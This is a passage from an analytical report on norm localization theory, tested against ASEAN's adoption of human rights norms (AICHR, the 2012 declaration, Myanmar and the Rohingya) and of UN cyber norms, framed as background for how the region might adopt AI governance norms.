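The political scientist Antje Wiener expects people to keep disputing a norm after they adopt it, especially if it is vague. *A Theory of Contestation* (Wiener 2017) uses fishing as an example. Almost everyone can support sustainable fishing and still argue about each measure needed to achieve it. A rule on the mesh size of nets leaves less to argue about, although a fisher can still break it. Wiener also expects more contestation from people with less access to the negotiations. Diplomats can change the terms of a fishing treaty while they negotiate it, but the fishers can only comply or resist. The OECD had no Southeast Asian members when it adopted its AI principles,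 so by this reasoning the region's governments had cause to contest them. Local companies and citizens may in turn contest their governments' versions.

Acharya attributes adaptation mostly to local actors. Zimmermann, in *Global Norms with a Local Face* (2017), objects that foreign promoters also take part. Her evidence comes from Guatemala after its civil war, where donors promoted children's rights, public access to information and international commissions on the rule of law. They first attached conditions and demanded full adoption. When Guatemalans contested the norms, the donors turned to persuasion and accepted some local changes, which they had not planned to do. Both sides compromised less when a norm was more precise. *More for Less* (2017), an article on the same cases, argues that they fit neither localization theory nor its usual competitors. Something similar may be happening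 in ASEAN, where an American aid agency helped write the discussion paper behind the generative AI supplement, so a foreign promoter was already involved while the "local" version was taking shape.

The simplest rival explanation is that governments act out of self-interest, adopting what is cheap or what somebody else pays for. Wiener notes, for instance, that conditions attached to membership sped up the European Union's eastward enlargement. If this explanation is right, we would expect ASEAN to keep the clauses that cost nothing, avoid expensive ones unless a donor pays, and let projects lapse when the money stops.

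Interest and fit are hard to separate when they favour the same choice, so the most useful evidence comes from clauses where they conflict. A promise to comment publicly on how a neighbour's police use facial recognition would cost almost no money, but it would violate non-interference. Training officials from the poorer members would be expensive but raise no such objection. If ASEAN dropped the promise and paid for the training itself, fit would explain its choices better than cost. Public criticism also has political costs, so a defender of the interest account could reply that cost still explains the result. But if "cost" includes anything a government dislikes, no evidence could count against that account.

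### Is localization theory too easy to confirm?

Partial adoption is the usual outcome for foreign norms, so a theory that predicts it will usually look right. Zimmermann uses "localization" for any outcome between rejection and full adoption. *Same Same or Different?* (2010), a working paper on Guatemala, tried to make this broad category more precise by adding "embedding" and "reshaping" as intermediate outcomes.

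Defenders can reply that some norms do fail the theory's test for localization. Acharya's own account of flexible engagement is one case. Another is the "responsibility to protect", the norm that states must protect their people from mass atrocities and that other states may act if they fail. David Capie disagreed with some scholars who thought Southeast Asia had localized it. A few governments had spoken of "sovereignty as responsibility", but the theory requires local actors to borrow a norm actively, and Capie saw little sign that they were driving its reception.

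This only partly answers the objection. Scholars applied the same theory to the same region and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that the theory needs firmer tests for when its terms apply.

A second objection is that the theory presents whoever gets to speak for "local" values too favourably. *Contesting the 'Responsibility to Protect' in Southeast Asia* (Maulana and Newman, 2022) examines how the region's governments responded to atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar and to the "war on drugs" in the Philippines. Elites stressed that ASEAN already had its own principles and frameworks for dealing with abuses. Governments used such arguments to resist international scrutiny and justify doing little. A researcher who only recorded the appeal to regional principles would be repeating the governments' defence.

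Acharya can answer that explaining an adaptation is not approving of it, and that his insider proponents may be activists as well as ministers. Still, Zimmermann finds that research on localization often treats it as desirable because it makes norms legitimate and stable. The Rohingya may not consider a norm legitimate just because ASEAN's ministers do.

The theory's most serious limitation when applied to AI safety is that it explains texts better than conduct. An organisation can make every institutional change that Acharya counts as a sign of localization and still do little in practice. Finnemore and Sikkink had a good reason to measure norms separately from behaviour, because otherwise nobody could ask whether norms affect behaviour, but an advocate of safety testing wants to know whether anyone runs the tests.

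A government that endorses a norm without changing its conduct may still be sincere. Jones and Jenne argue that ASEAN's weak member states lack the capacity for deeper cooperation. For example, a country may sincerely support testing AI models but have nobody able to do it.

### European ideas in Indonesia

Rüland's later study, *Constructing Regionalism Domestically* (2013), examined whether Indonesians who used European vocabulary about regional integration also accepted the ideas behind it. After the financial crisis, ASEAN began to use words such as "community" and "integration", which its governments had previously avoided as too European. Some scholars took the new vocabulary as a sign that regional organisations around the world were becoming more alike. In 2005 ASEAN's leaders decided to write a charter. A group of senior figures visited Brussels and recommended a dispute settlement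 mechanism, monitoring of compliance and sanctions for members that broke their commitments. The governments then adopted a much weaker text.

He analysed 173 newspaper articles and interviews by academics, officials, campaigners, journalists, business people and legislators, and conducted his own interviews in Indonesia and Singapore. Academics supplied about half of the newspaper material. Much of it concerned the 2008 debate over ratifying the Charter, in which two leading scholars advised parliament to reject the text because it was too weak.

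Rüland found three main arguments for a stronger ASEAN: it would help Indonesia cope with the rise of China and India, it could promote democracy and human rights, and it might improve life for poorer people. He connects all three to older Indonesian ideas, above all the "free and active" foreign policy that Vice President Mohammed Hatta set out in 1948 and the country's long-standing claim to lead the region. Promoting democracy gave that claim a moral basis as well as a geographical one. Calls to loosen ASEAN's non-interference rule also fit Indonesia's attachment to its own sovereignty, because Indonesians expected their country to interfere in others' affairs, not the reverse.

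They dropped the supranational part of the European model, in which states cede some sovereignty to a higher body. Proposals for majority voting and sanctions remained part of the Indonesian debate, though most other ASEAN governments opposed them.

The people Rüland studied adopted European vocabulary more than European conduct. In Indonesia's dispute with Malaysia over the Ambalat sea area, most of them preferred bilateral talks to ASEAN's procedures. When a free trade agreement between ASEAN and China took full effect in 2010, Indonesian businesses, unions and even some officials wanted to renegotiate it. Rüland concludes that most supported legal rules for the region only when they expected Indonesia to benefit.

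This is good evidence against simple imitation, since Indonesians used European words to pursue quite different aims. It is weaker evidence for localization over self-interest. Many governments would like binding rules for their neighbours and flexibility for themselves, and self-interest can explain that without a cognitive prior. Rüland's list of older ideas is also so long that almost any foreign idea would match something on it. The list runs from precolonial kingdoms and shadow theatre to socialism and the corporatism of President Suharto's regime.

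Rüland adds that localization needs room for public argument, which Indonesia had after it became a democracy. Vietnam and Laos have much less room for it. Officials there may still adapt a foreign norm, but outsiders will find it harder to see who argued for what.

### Five questions for a borrowed norm

The objections can be turned into a checklist for any AI text, law or body with foreign origins:

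1. What wording did the adopters keep? The comparison should use the text they actually worked from, which may be a neighbour's version. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) argues that localized norms often spread to other countries and up to international bodies.
2. What did they prune? Losing a clause matters most when the norm cannot serve its purpose without it.
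3. Onto which local norm did they graft it? The local norm must be older than the import, and local actors must have invoked it at the time. A resemblance that a scholar notices later is not enough.
4. What institution did they create? A new body needs a mandate, staff and money. Giving an existing body a new task also counts.
5. What conduct changed? Someone must do something because of the norm that they would not otherwise have done. If nothing changed, officials may have lacked either the will or the means.

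The answers form different patterns:

| | Localization | Decoupling | Displacement | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording kept | The core | Some or all | Nearly all | Little or none |
| Pruned | Parts that conflict with local norms | Varies | Little | The core |
| Local norm | Supports the new norm | May appear in the text | Gives way to the new norm | Serves as a reason to refuse |
| Institution | New tasks or bodies under the old goals | Exists but changes little | Enforces the new norm over the old one | None, or a token |
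| Conduct | Moves towards the norm's purpose | Stays the same | Changes, and the old practice ends | Stays the same |

Localization differs from decoupling in whether conduct changes. A text can have a clear local graft and careful pruning, but if practice stays the same after a fair amount of time, the text is localized and the practice is decoupled. For a document only a few months old, it may be too early to say. Copying a foreign text word for word is decoupling if nobody acts on it. If people do act on it, it is displacement if it replaced an older norm and ordinary adoption if there was none.

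Silence should not count as rejection either. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, an article on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, points out that governments that reject a norm nearly always explain why. A government that has never discussed a norm has neither adopted nor rejected it.

The adopters' interests could still explain any of these patterns. Ruling that out requires checking who paid and whether the adopters dropped anything they did not want even though it would have cost them nothing.

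An invented case illustrates localization. A foreign code requires banks that use AI to explain every loan they refuse and to publish an outside audit of their refusals. A Southeast Asian country keeps the duty to explain but replaces the public audit with a confidential report to the central bank. Officials present the duty as an extension of an old rule that village credit cooperatives must hear their members' complaints, and the central bank opens a complaints office. A year later, applicants are getting real reasons and banks have reversed some bad decisions.

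It would instead be decoupling if the office opened but every applicant got the same meaningless letter. It would be displacement if the country had long protected a bank's right to refuse loans without giving reasons, then abolished that right and adopted the whole code, including the audit. It would be rejection if the central bank had defended that right and turned down the code.

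## What happened when ASEAN adopted human rights norms?

ASEAN's members have been adapting human rights norms for more than thirty years, long enough to compare what they signed with what they did. Some of the same language has reappeared in the region's AI guides.

The foreign text in this case is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Burma, the Philippines and Thailand voted for it. Most of the rest of Southeast Asia was still under colonial rule or fighting to end it, so later governments there could reasonably say that their countries had no say in the declaration.

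### The Asian values debate

After the Cold War, Western governments attached human rights conditions to aid and trade more often. In spring 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to agree on a position before a UN human rights conference in Vienna. In the Bangkok Declaration, they accepted that human rights are "universal in nature" but wanted "national and regional particularities" taken into account. They also opposed human rights conditions on aid and reaffirmed non-interference.

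The declaration became a central text in the Asian values debate. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, and Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister at the time, argued that Asian societies put family, order and community ahead of the individual. They also thought poor countries needed stable government before they needed Western liberties. Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, made a narrower case. He agreed that no state may practise genocide, torture or slavery, but thought the content of many other rights was still open to argument and that the West could not settle it alone.

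Some of the best-known replies came from Asians. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, found support for popular sovereignty in the Confucian philosopher Mencius. The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that Asia's traditions were too varied to share one set of values. More than a hundred Asian non-governmental organisations held their own meeting in Bangkok and declared that defending human rights in another country does not encroach on its sovereignty.

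That meeting is a problem for localization theory as well as for Lee and Mahathir. If campaigners from the region already held universalist views in 1993, the cognitive prior that ASEAN later defended reflected the views of its governments more than those of its societies. The financial crisis of 1997 weakened the claim that authoritarian order produces growth, but diplomats kept using phrases from the Bangkok Declaration.

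### Sixteen years to a commission

A month after the Vienna conference, ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed to consider a regional human rights mechanism, but they took little further action for years. The Working Group for an ASEAN Human Rights Mechanism, a network of lawyers, legislators and activists, kept the idea under discussion by meeting officials regularly. In 2000 it gave them a draft agreement for a commission that could investigate abuses and receive complaints from individuals. Its members were more effective insider proponents than Anwar and Surin had been, perhaps because they asked for an institution without singling out any government.

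In its 2007 Charter, ASEAN promised to create a human rights body. All members signed, including Myanmar, whose army had crushed protests led by Buddhist monks two months earlier. Article 14 left the foreign ministers to decide the body's powers. Indonesia and Thailand wanted it to protect people as well as promote awareness of rights, while Myanmar, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia wanted it to do less. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, the reluctant governments set the limits on its powers.

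ASEAN adopted the terms of reference for the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR) in Thailand on 23 October 2009. They make AICHR a "consultative body" and give it 14 tasks, most of which concern promoting human rights. It can run training, raise public awareness, encourage governments to ratify treaties, write studies on themes such as migration, and advise other ASEAN bodies on request. Its closest power to one of inquiry is that it can "obtain information" from member states, but the terms give it no way to make a government answer.

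Each government appoints one representative to the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR) for a three-year term, renewable once. Representatives answer to their governments, which can replace them at any time. AICHR decides by consensus, so a representative whose government is accused of abuse can block any joint response. Money from outside ASEAN may pay only for promotion, training and education, so foreign donors cannot fund investigations.

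Most importantly, AICHR has no power to formally receive a petition, investigate it, rule on it or order a remedy. Commissions in Africa and the Americas can at least consider individual petitions, and the European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments. At AICHR's first meeting, in 2010, relatives of people killed in the Maguindanao massacre in the Philippines tried to submit a complaint, but the representatives declined to receive it. AICHR later let people send complaints through the ASEAN Secretariat, according to a London School of Economics guide, but it still has no duty to decide them.

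The 2009 terms of reference required a review after five years, which was one of Indonesia's conditions for accepting them. The International Commission of Jurists, in *Memorandum on the Terms of Reference of the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission* (2014), urged AICHR to consult widely during that review. The limits on complaints remained in place after the review.

### The Universal Declaration, edited

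AICHR's representatives also drafted the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, which the leaders of the ten member states adopted in Phnom Penh on 18 November 2012. Much of it follows the Universal Declaration closely. The drafters even kept the opening statement that people are born "free and equal in dignity and rights". They also affirmed, in separate articles, all the civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights in the 1948 text. The changes are in the details:

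| Subject | Universal Declaration (1948) | ASEAN declaration (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Everyone has a right to one | A right to one "as prescribed by law" |
| Asylum | A right to seek and enjoy it | A right to seek and receive it under the host state's laws and applicable international agreements |
| Religion | Includes the freedom to change religion and to practise it in public | Mentions neither, but calls for an end to religious hatred and discrimination |
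| Assembly and association | Both | Peaceful assembly only |
| Trade unions | A right to form and join them | The same right, subject to national law |
| Development | No separate right | An "inalienable" right |
| Peace | No separate right | A right to peace within an ASEAN framework |
| Final safeguards | Nobody may use the rights against the purposes and principles of the United Nations | Nobody may use the text to undermine the purposes and principles of ASEAN |

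ASEAN also updated some rights. The 2012 text covers human trafficking, personal data, disability, safe drinking water and a "safe, clean and sustainable environment".

The rights to development and peace also came from outside ASEAN, since UN bodies had been debating both for decades. ASEAN linked the right to peace to its own tradition by placing it in a framework of "neutrality and freedom", which recalls the neutrality zone of 1971. In the article on development, the governments accepted that a lack of development cannot justify human rights violations, and so gave up, at least on paper, one of the main arguments for Asian values.

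Three of the general principles that open the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration can qualify every right that follows. Article 6 requires people to balance their rights with "the performance of corresponding duties". The Universal Declaration also mentions duties to the community, but it does not require anyone to weigh rights against them. A government could read Article 6 to mean that a citizen who neglects a duty has a weaker claim to a right.

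Article 7 repeats the Vienna conference's formula that human rights are universal and indivisible, then adds that governments must consider them in "the regional and national context". The Vienna text also referred to regional particularities, but in the same sentence it made states responsible for protecting all rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. ASEAN kept the reference and pruned the duty that followed, which reversed the sentence's emphasis, although Article 6 does give states the primary responsibility for protecting rights.

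Article 8 of the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration allows limits on rights for the sake of public morality, among other things. The clause stays close to its source, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, though critics attacked it heavily. Both texts permit limits for morality, public order and the general welfare "in a democratic society", and ASEAN added national security, public health and public safety. Article 8 departs more seriously from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which attaches limits to particular rights and does not let states suspend the ban on torture, even in an emergency. Six of ASEAN's ten members had already ratified the covenant.

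### The only text that everyone would sign

Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked the leaders to postpone the adoption, partly because AICHR had drafted the declaration without proper public consultation. HRonlinePH's *Civil society rejects flawed ASEAN Human Rights Declaration* (2012) reproduces a statement in which campaigners vowed to reject the text and asked the leaders to send it back for revision. They objected most to its general principles. The headline of Santosa and Ririhena's Jakarta Post report, *ASEAN leaders adopt lame-duck rights declaration* (2012), was about as critical.

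Defenders of the text usually argued that a stronger one was impractical. A version that satisfied Pillay would have needed the signatures of two one-party states (Vietnam and Laos), an absolute monarchy (Brunei) and Myanmar, which had only just begun to loosen military rule. Termsak Chalermpalanupap, an official at the ASEAN Secretariat, had defended AICHR similarly, arguing that ASEAN had never designed any of its bodies to punish a member. On this view, campaigners can cite even a weak text, and later governments can improve it.

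The defence is right about what was negotiable in 2012, but it assumes that a weak regional text is better than none. The declaration lets a government under criticism say that it follows the region's own standard, when otherwise it could be judged only against global ones. Maulana and Newman found Southeast Asian elites using ASEAN's frameworks in much this way.

ASEAN's leaders reduced that danger by promising, in the statement that adopted the declaration, to implement it in accordance with the Universal Declaration and the Vienna text. A campaigner can therefore argue that Article 7 should never lower the global standard. But the campaigner would struggle to find a body with the authority to uphold that argument, because AICHR cannot hear the case and ASEAN has no human rights court.

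On 15 December 2012, less than a month after ASEAN adopted the declaration, Sombath Somphone, a well-known Lao development worker, disappeared after police stopped his car in Vientiane. Security cameras recorded other men taking him away. Article 12 of the declaration prohibits abduction, but AICHR never published findings on his case.

### ASEAN and the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar's Rakhine State. A 1982 citizenship law left most of them stateless, so a right to nationality "as prescribed by law" gave them very little protection.

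In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, Myanmar's army began what it called a clearance campaign. Hundreds of thousands of people fled to Bangladesh within weeks. In September the Philippines, as ASEAN's chair, issued a statement that condemned the attacks on Myanmar's security forces and did not use the word "Rohingya". Malaysia publicly dissociated itself from the statement, which ASEAN members rarely do. ASEAN then concentrated on relief supplies and plans for the refugees' return. Both were useful, and neither required ASEAN to assign blame, which it wanted to avoid.

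Gambia, in West Africa, brought the legal case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019. Several ASEAN members were parties to the Genocide Convention and could have brought the same case. On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that the court found Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, and ordered the country to compensate the victims, prosecute those responsible and allow the refugees to return safely. Pillay, whose criticism ASEAN's leaders had ignored in 2012, was one of the judges.

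Some members quickly responded individually. The Philippines backed the ruling and stressed the importance of complying with it, according to DVB, a Burmese news organisation. Singapore's foreign ministry said it respected the judgment and was studying its effects (Ng, 2026, *Singapore respects ICJ ruling in genocide case against Myanmar*). Such comments on a fellow member would have been harder to imagine in 1998, when Surin could not get his colleagues to accept the principle of open discussion. The court's ruling probably made it easier for members to comment.

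### Myanmar since the coup

The Myanmar army seized power on 1 February 2021 and detained the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. In April, ASEAN's leaders invited the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, to Jakarta and agreed on the Five-Point Consensus. *ASEAN sets conditions for Myanmar's return to summit* (Millenas, 2026) lists the points: an end to violence, dialogue among the parties, mediation by a special envoy, humanitarian aid and a visit by the envoy. None mentions human rights. The chair's accompanying statement mentioned a call to release political prisoners, but only as something the leaders had "heard".

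Min Aung Hlaing did not carry out the plan, and in October 2021 ASEAN barred him from its summit. Since then ASEAN has let Myanmar send only non-political representatives, and it later extended the rule to foreign ministers' meetings. It also gave Myanmar's 2026 turn as chair to the Philippines. This was a large step because ASEAN's members had defended non-interference so firmly, and the exclusion is the best evidence that ASEAN's conduct has changed.

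ASEAN's leaders did not cite the Human Rights Declaration when they excluded Min Aung Hlaing from their October 2021 summit. They pointed to the lack of progress on the Five-Point Consensus, and Singapore said the decision was necessary to protect ASEAN's credibility. Min Aung Hlaing had broken a promise he made to the other leaders in person. When Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya in 2017, ASEAN did not exclude the country's government from any meeting. In 2021, ASEAN may therefore have been enforcing a norm that members should not embarrass the group.

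Later reviews became repetitive. In their published decision of October 2025, ASEAN leaders recorded a "lack of substantive progress" and denounced attacks on civilians. After the May 2026 summit, they noted "minimal progress" (Yang, 2026, *ASEAN reaffirms Five-Point Consensus*). The UN estimated that the war in Myanmar had by then killed 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million.

Pressure to relax the ban came from inside ASEAN. Thailand and several other members had increased their contacts with Min Aung Hlaing, who had become president. Just before the November summit, Joanne Lin (2026) argued in *ASEAN must hold the line on Five-Point Consensus for Myanmar's reintegration* that ASEAN should let Myanmar return after real progress, rather than in the hope that progress would follow.

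At that summit, in Manila on 15 November, the leaders kept the exclusion for now. A civil servant, the head of the foreign ministry's ASEAN department, represented Myanmar. The leaders also adopted "calibrated engagement", a phrase that Thailand had promoted (AFP, *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar*, 2026). They said that ASEAN "may consider the gradual restoration" of full representation if Myanmar made "sustained and concrete progress". They also encouraged individual members to engage with Myanmar in consultation with the chair (Lema and Flores, *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return*, 2026). They set no deadline and no measure of progress, so a later summit could easily declare the condition met.

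The sanction still mattered to Myanmar's government, which found the outcome humiliating. It called the decision "unfair and imbalanced", and Min Aung Hlaing told parliament that he was reconsidering the country's ties with ASEAN, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar's army-backed government calls ASEAN decision 'unfair and imbalanced'* (2026). On 4 December, ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights and the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar, a group of independent experts, asked ASEAN to go further by cutting all ties with the military in light of the genocide ruling and recognising the country's other political and ethnic leaders.

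The self-interest explanation fits this history fairly well. In 2021, sitting beside Min Aung Hlaing would have made ASEAN's meetings with Western leaders difficult. By late 2026, American officials had held secret talks with his government and several neighbours wanted to do business with it, so the ban had more drawbacks and fewer benefits for ASEAN. ASEAN began to ease the ban at about the same time, although the killing continued.

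### Where the norm has grown

ASEAN has gone further on some rights than on others. In 2015 its leaders signed a binding convention against trafficking in persons. Trafficking is a human rights abuse, but the culprits are usually criminals, and governments were glad to have more police cooperation.

ASEAN listed a right to a safe, clean and sustainable environment in 2012, ten years before the UN General Assembly voted to recognise a similar right. Cambodia abstained in that vote. In October 2025, however, ASEAN's leaders adopted a separate declaration on the right to a safe, clean, healthy and sustainable environment, which needed Cambodia's agreement under the consensus rule. Campaigners had wanted a binding agreement and the declaration is voluntary, but AICHR, which led the drafting, had developed a single phrase from 2012 into a regional text.

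This is the kind of gradual growth that defenders of the 2012 declaration promised, but it has not reached the rights that threaten governments most directly. For instance, ASEAN has not added the freedom of association that the declaration left out, or given AICHR the power to investigate complaints. A norm cascade should eventually fill such gaps, but there is little sign of one after more than a decade.

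### Localization or decoupling?

On the checklist for borrowed norms, the ASEAN declaration looks like localization on every question except the last, which is whether conduct changed. ASEAN kept most of the global wording and pruned the parts that conflicted with state control. It grafted the rest onto non-interference, the 1971 neutrality zone and the language of the Bangkok Declaration, which all predated the ASEAN declaration and were invoked by officials at the time. It also created a commission with a mandate and regular meetings. Conduct changed much less. Myanmar's exclusion is the main exception, and ASEAN justified it on other grounds.

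ASEAN may also have pruned the core of the human rights norm. Human rights give individuals a claim against their own government and make a government's treatment of its people a legitimate concern of others. ASEAN kept the individual's claim in words but dropped nearly every means by which a neighbour or regional body could act on it. This is a borderline case in Acharya's terms, because he allows pruning only if the norm's core survives.

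Scholars disagree about why ASEAN adopted human rights norms. Hiro Katsumata argued in 2009 that its members were imitating the West so that others would accept ASEAN as a legitimate modern organisation. That explains why governments with poor records wanted a human rights body at all, and it predicts decoupling, or adopting norms without following them. It does not explain why the drafters edited the 2012 declaration so carefully. They seem to have cared what the words meant, since a government that wanted Western approval could have copied the Universal Declaration and ignored it. That would have pleased Pillay more and required no more of the government in practice.

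Mathew Davies doubts that the declaration's wording expressed a shared regional identity. He argues that ASEAN's governments agreed to it for different reasons and continued to disagree about human rights. Article 7 leaves room for this disagreement, because a reformer in Manila can quote its beginning and an official in Hanoi can quote its end. If Davies is right, the term "ASEAN's cognitive prior" partly describes what ten governments could tolerate.

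Catherine Renshaw is more hopeful about regional institutions. She thinks they can give global norms a local legitimacy that outside pressure lacks, and that people inside the region can use them to argue with their governments. The environment declaration supports her view, as does the trafficking convention to some extent. The Rohingya example does not, because the people who most needed the regional system had no standing in it, and a court in The Hague eventually heard their case.

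The result is best described as a text adapted to the region and a practice that did not match it. Lack of capacity explains little of this gap, since receiving a complaint takes few resources and the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR) had people available to read one. Member governments did not want AICHR to have the power to receive complaints, so they left it out of the terms of reference.

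## What happened when ASEAN adopted cyber norms?

ASEAN moved much faster on cyber norms than it had on human rights. In 2018 its ministers accepted eleven UN norms unchanged, three years after a group of experts had written them. Members have since trained thousands of officials and opened a regional response centre, but they have done little about the norms that would restrain their own hackers.

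### Eleven norms for governments

Experts from twenty governments, including Malaysia's, wrote the norms for the UN in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus that year. They are voluntary and apply to states. ASEAN (2025) reprints the agreed wording in its checklist for implementing them, where each norm has a letter. Three of them read roughly as follows:

- Norm (c): a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with computers. If Thailand tells Malaysia that a foreign intelligence service is attacking Thai hospitals through a server in Penang, Malaysia should not ignore the message.
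- Norm (f): a state should not, contrary to international law, intentionally damage critical infrastructure such as power grids, or knowingly support others who do. Switching off a neighbour's electricity would probably break this norm, but spying on its power company would not.
- Norm (k): a state should not harm another state's computer emergency response team (CERT), the specialists who help when hackers break into important systems. It should not use its own team for attacks either.

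Under the other eight norms, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the evidence about an incident, work together against cybercrime and terrorism, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, secure supply chains and encourage people to report software flaws. A government might want to do most of this anyway, whereas norms (f) and (k) limit what it may do to others.

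The norms also included principles that ASEAN already supported. In their April 2018 statement on cybersecurity, ASEAN's leaders affirmed state sovereignty over online activity and jurisdiction over equipment on a state's territory. DKI APCSS (2018), a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, pointed out that the UN experts' 2015 report contained the same principles. ASEAN could therefore cite the UN report in support of sovereignty, its own strongest norm, which it could never do with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

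### What "in principle" left open

Singapore chaired ASEAN in 2018. In April, the leaders told ministers to identify "a concrete list of voluntary, practical norms" (ASEAN, 2018). On 19 September, the ministers responsible for cybersecurity met in Singapore and "agreed to subscribe in-principle" to all eleven norms, according to the chairman's statement (ASEAN, 2018). They also agreed to focus on training and other help for members implementing the norms. ASEAN was the first regional organisation to subscribe.

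The ministers postponed most of the difficult questions by agreeing only "in principle". They set no deadline and assigned nobody to check compliance. No government had to say what it thought "knowingly" meant, or which of its own activities the norms ruled out. The conference was also an informal body, so it sent its conclusions to the leaders' summit only "for notation", meaning the leaders would take note of them. In a joint statement with the United States later that year, ASEAN (2018) promised to promote "certain" voluntary norms, without saying which ones.

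ASEAN's ministers did not need to cut any of the norms before accepting them, because the wording let each government decide later, in private, which ones to act on.

### A checklist for officials

Malaysia and Singapore led the work of putting the norms into practice. A draft of ASEAN's cybersecurity strategy for 2021–2025 described their task as charting a roadmap at a comfortable pace, and ASEAN had once described the ASEAN Regional Forum in similar terms. A committee to coordinate cyber policy across ASEAN's many bodies first met in November 2020, with Laos as chair. A year later ASEAN adopted a regional action plan, which matched the norms with training and other practical projects.

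The checklist took longer. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the UN's disarmament office started it in 2020, and regional officials worked on it in workshops from 2022. Members finished it in September 2024, and ASEAN published it in February 2025.

For each norm, the checklist gives optional steps under five headings (policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomacy) and suggests which agencies should handle them. For norm (k), a government could publish a list of its response teams, write a code of conduct that reminds their staff not to take part in attacks, and declare publicly that it will never use the teams for malicious purposes. An official in a small ministry can start on these steps without first deciding what "responsible state behaviour" means.

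The checklist covers some norms in much more detail than others. It gives fifteen operational steps for norm (g), on protecting one's own infrastructure, but only one for norm (e), on human rights, which is to educate the public about their rights on the internet. ASEAN left norm (e) itself intact but softened the instructions for carrying it out. The norm refers to a UN Human Rights Council resolution, which affirmed that the rights people have offline must also be protected online. The checklist suggests that governments, "where applicable", review their policies to see whether those rights "could be extended online".

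ASEAN addressed the checklist to "all States", including small ones with limited capacity, and Singapore hopes that countries outside the region will use it. If they do, ASEAN will have helped spread a norm it first adopted from elsewhere, which Acharya would count as amplification.

### Training centres and a regional response team

ASEAN has two main training centres for cybersecurity. Singapore set up the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence in 2018 and committed S$30 million to it over five years. In its strategy for 2026–2030, ASEAN (2026) reports that the centre has trained 2,033 senior officials in 69 programmes. A Japanese-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials by July 2025. RSIS's *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, explains that the Thai centre emphasises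 technical skills while Singapore's covers law, strategy and the norms themselves. These attendance figures don't show whether anyone worked differently afterwards, and ASEAN's new strategy calls for training with "tangible outcomes".

The ASEAN Regional CERT had a slower start. ASEAN first raised the idea in its technology plan for 2016–2020. In February 2023, members agreed on how the team would operate, but it had no host or funding until Singapore offered that August to provide both. Members accepted in February 2024, and the office opened on 16 October 2024. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024), Singapore is paying the full cost, US$10.1 million over ten years. A task force under a rotating coordinator guides the work, and Malaysia chaired its first meeting.

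The team's eight functions include helping national teams share information, maintaining a network of expert contacts, hosting meetings and training, running exercises and supporting awareness campaigns. None lets it investigate a member or identify an attacker. The functions extend regional cooperation that is much older than the UN norms. Singapore has hosted an annual incident drill for the region's response teams since 2006.

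By October 2025 the team's system for exchanging information on threats and incidents was running, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Chairman's Statement of the 10th ASEAN Ministerial Conference on Cybersecurity* (2025). The system is probably the closest thing ASEAN has to a model for reporting AI incidents. Neither that statement nor the new strategy gives the number of reports members have exchanged, so it is unclear how much they use the system.

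### The current strategy and the UN forum

Malaysia led the drafting of the 2026–2030 strategy, as The Star reported in *Malaysia leads Asean cybersecurity charge* (2025). ASEAN's leaders welcomed the strategy's endorsement in May 2026. In the strategy, ASEAN counts 17 of the previous strategy's 19 initiatives as complete, but this overstates its progress. The initiative on the UN norms, for example, was only to develop the action plan, so ASEAN could complete it without any member carrying out a norm.

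ASEAN proposes many studies, exercises and guidelines for the next five years. One proposal is a periodic review of how the checklist is working, which members could share with the UN. ASEAN is more careful about commitments to restraint, proposing only to "consider" a statement against damaging critical infrastructure and another against attacking response teams. Its ministers had already subscribed to both norms eight years earlier.

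The UN has put little pressure on ASEAN to go further. A working group of all member states adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* welcomed the agreement but found that negotiators had weakened the language on carrying out the norms. ASEAN's ministers supported the forum and asked the UN to keep its cyber talks in a single process, because small states cannot staff several.

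The forum held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. Russia used the session to press for legally binding agreements, according to a Russian account, NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Working groups on security threats and on capacity-building meet from 7 to 11 December. Global Partners Digital (2026), a British advocacy group, warned that the forum's consensus rule could make it slower and less ambitious if members treat the rule as requiring unanimity, a problem ASEAN has faced since 1967.

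### Naming attackers and restraining one's own

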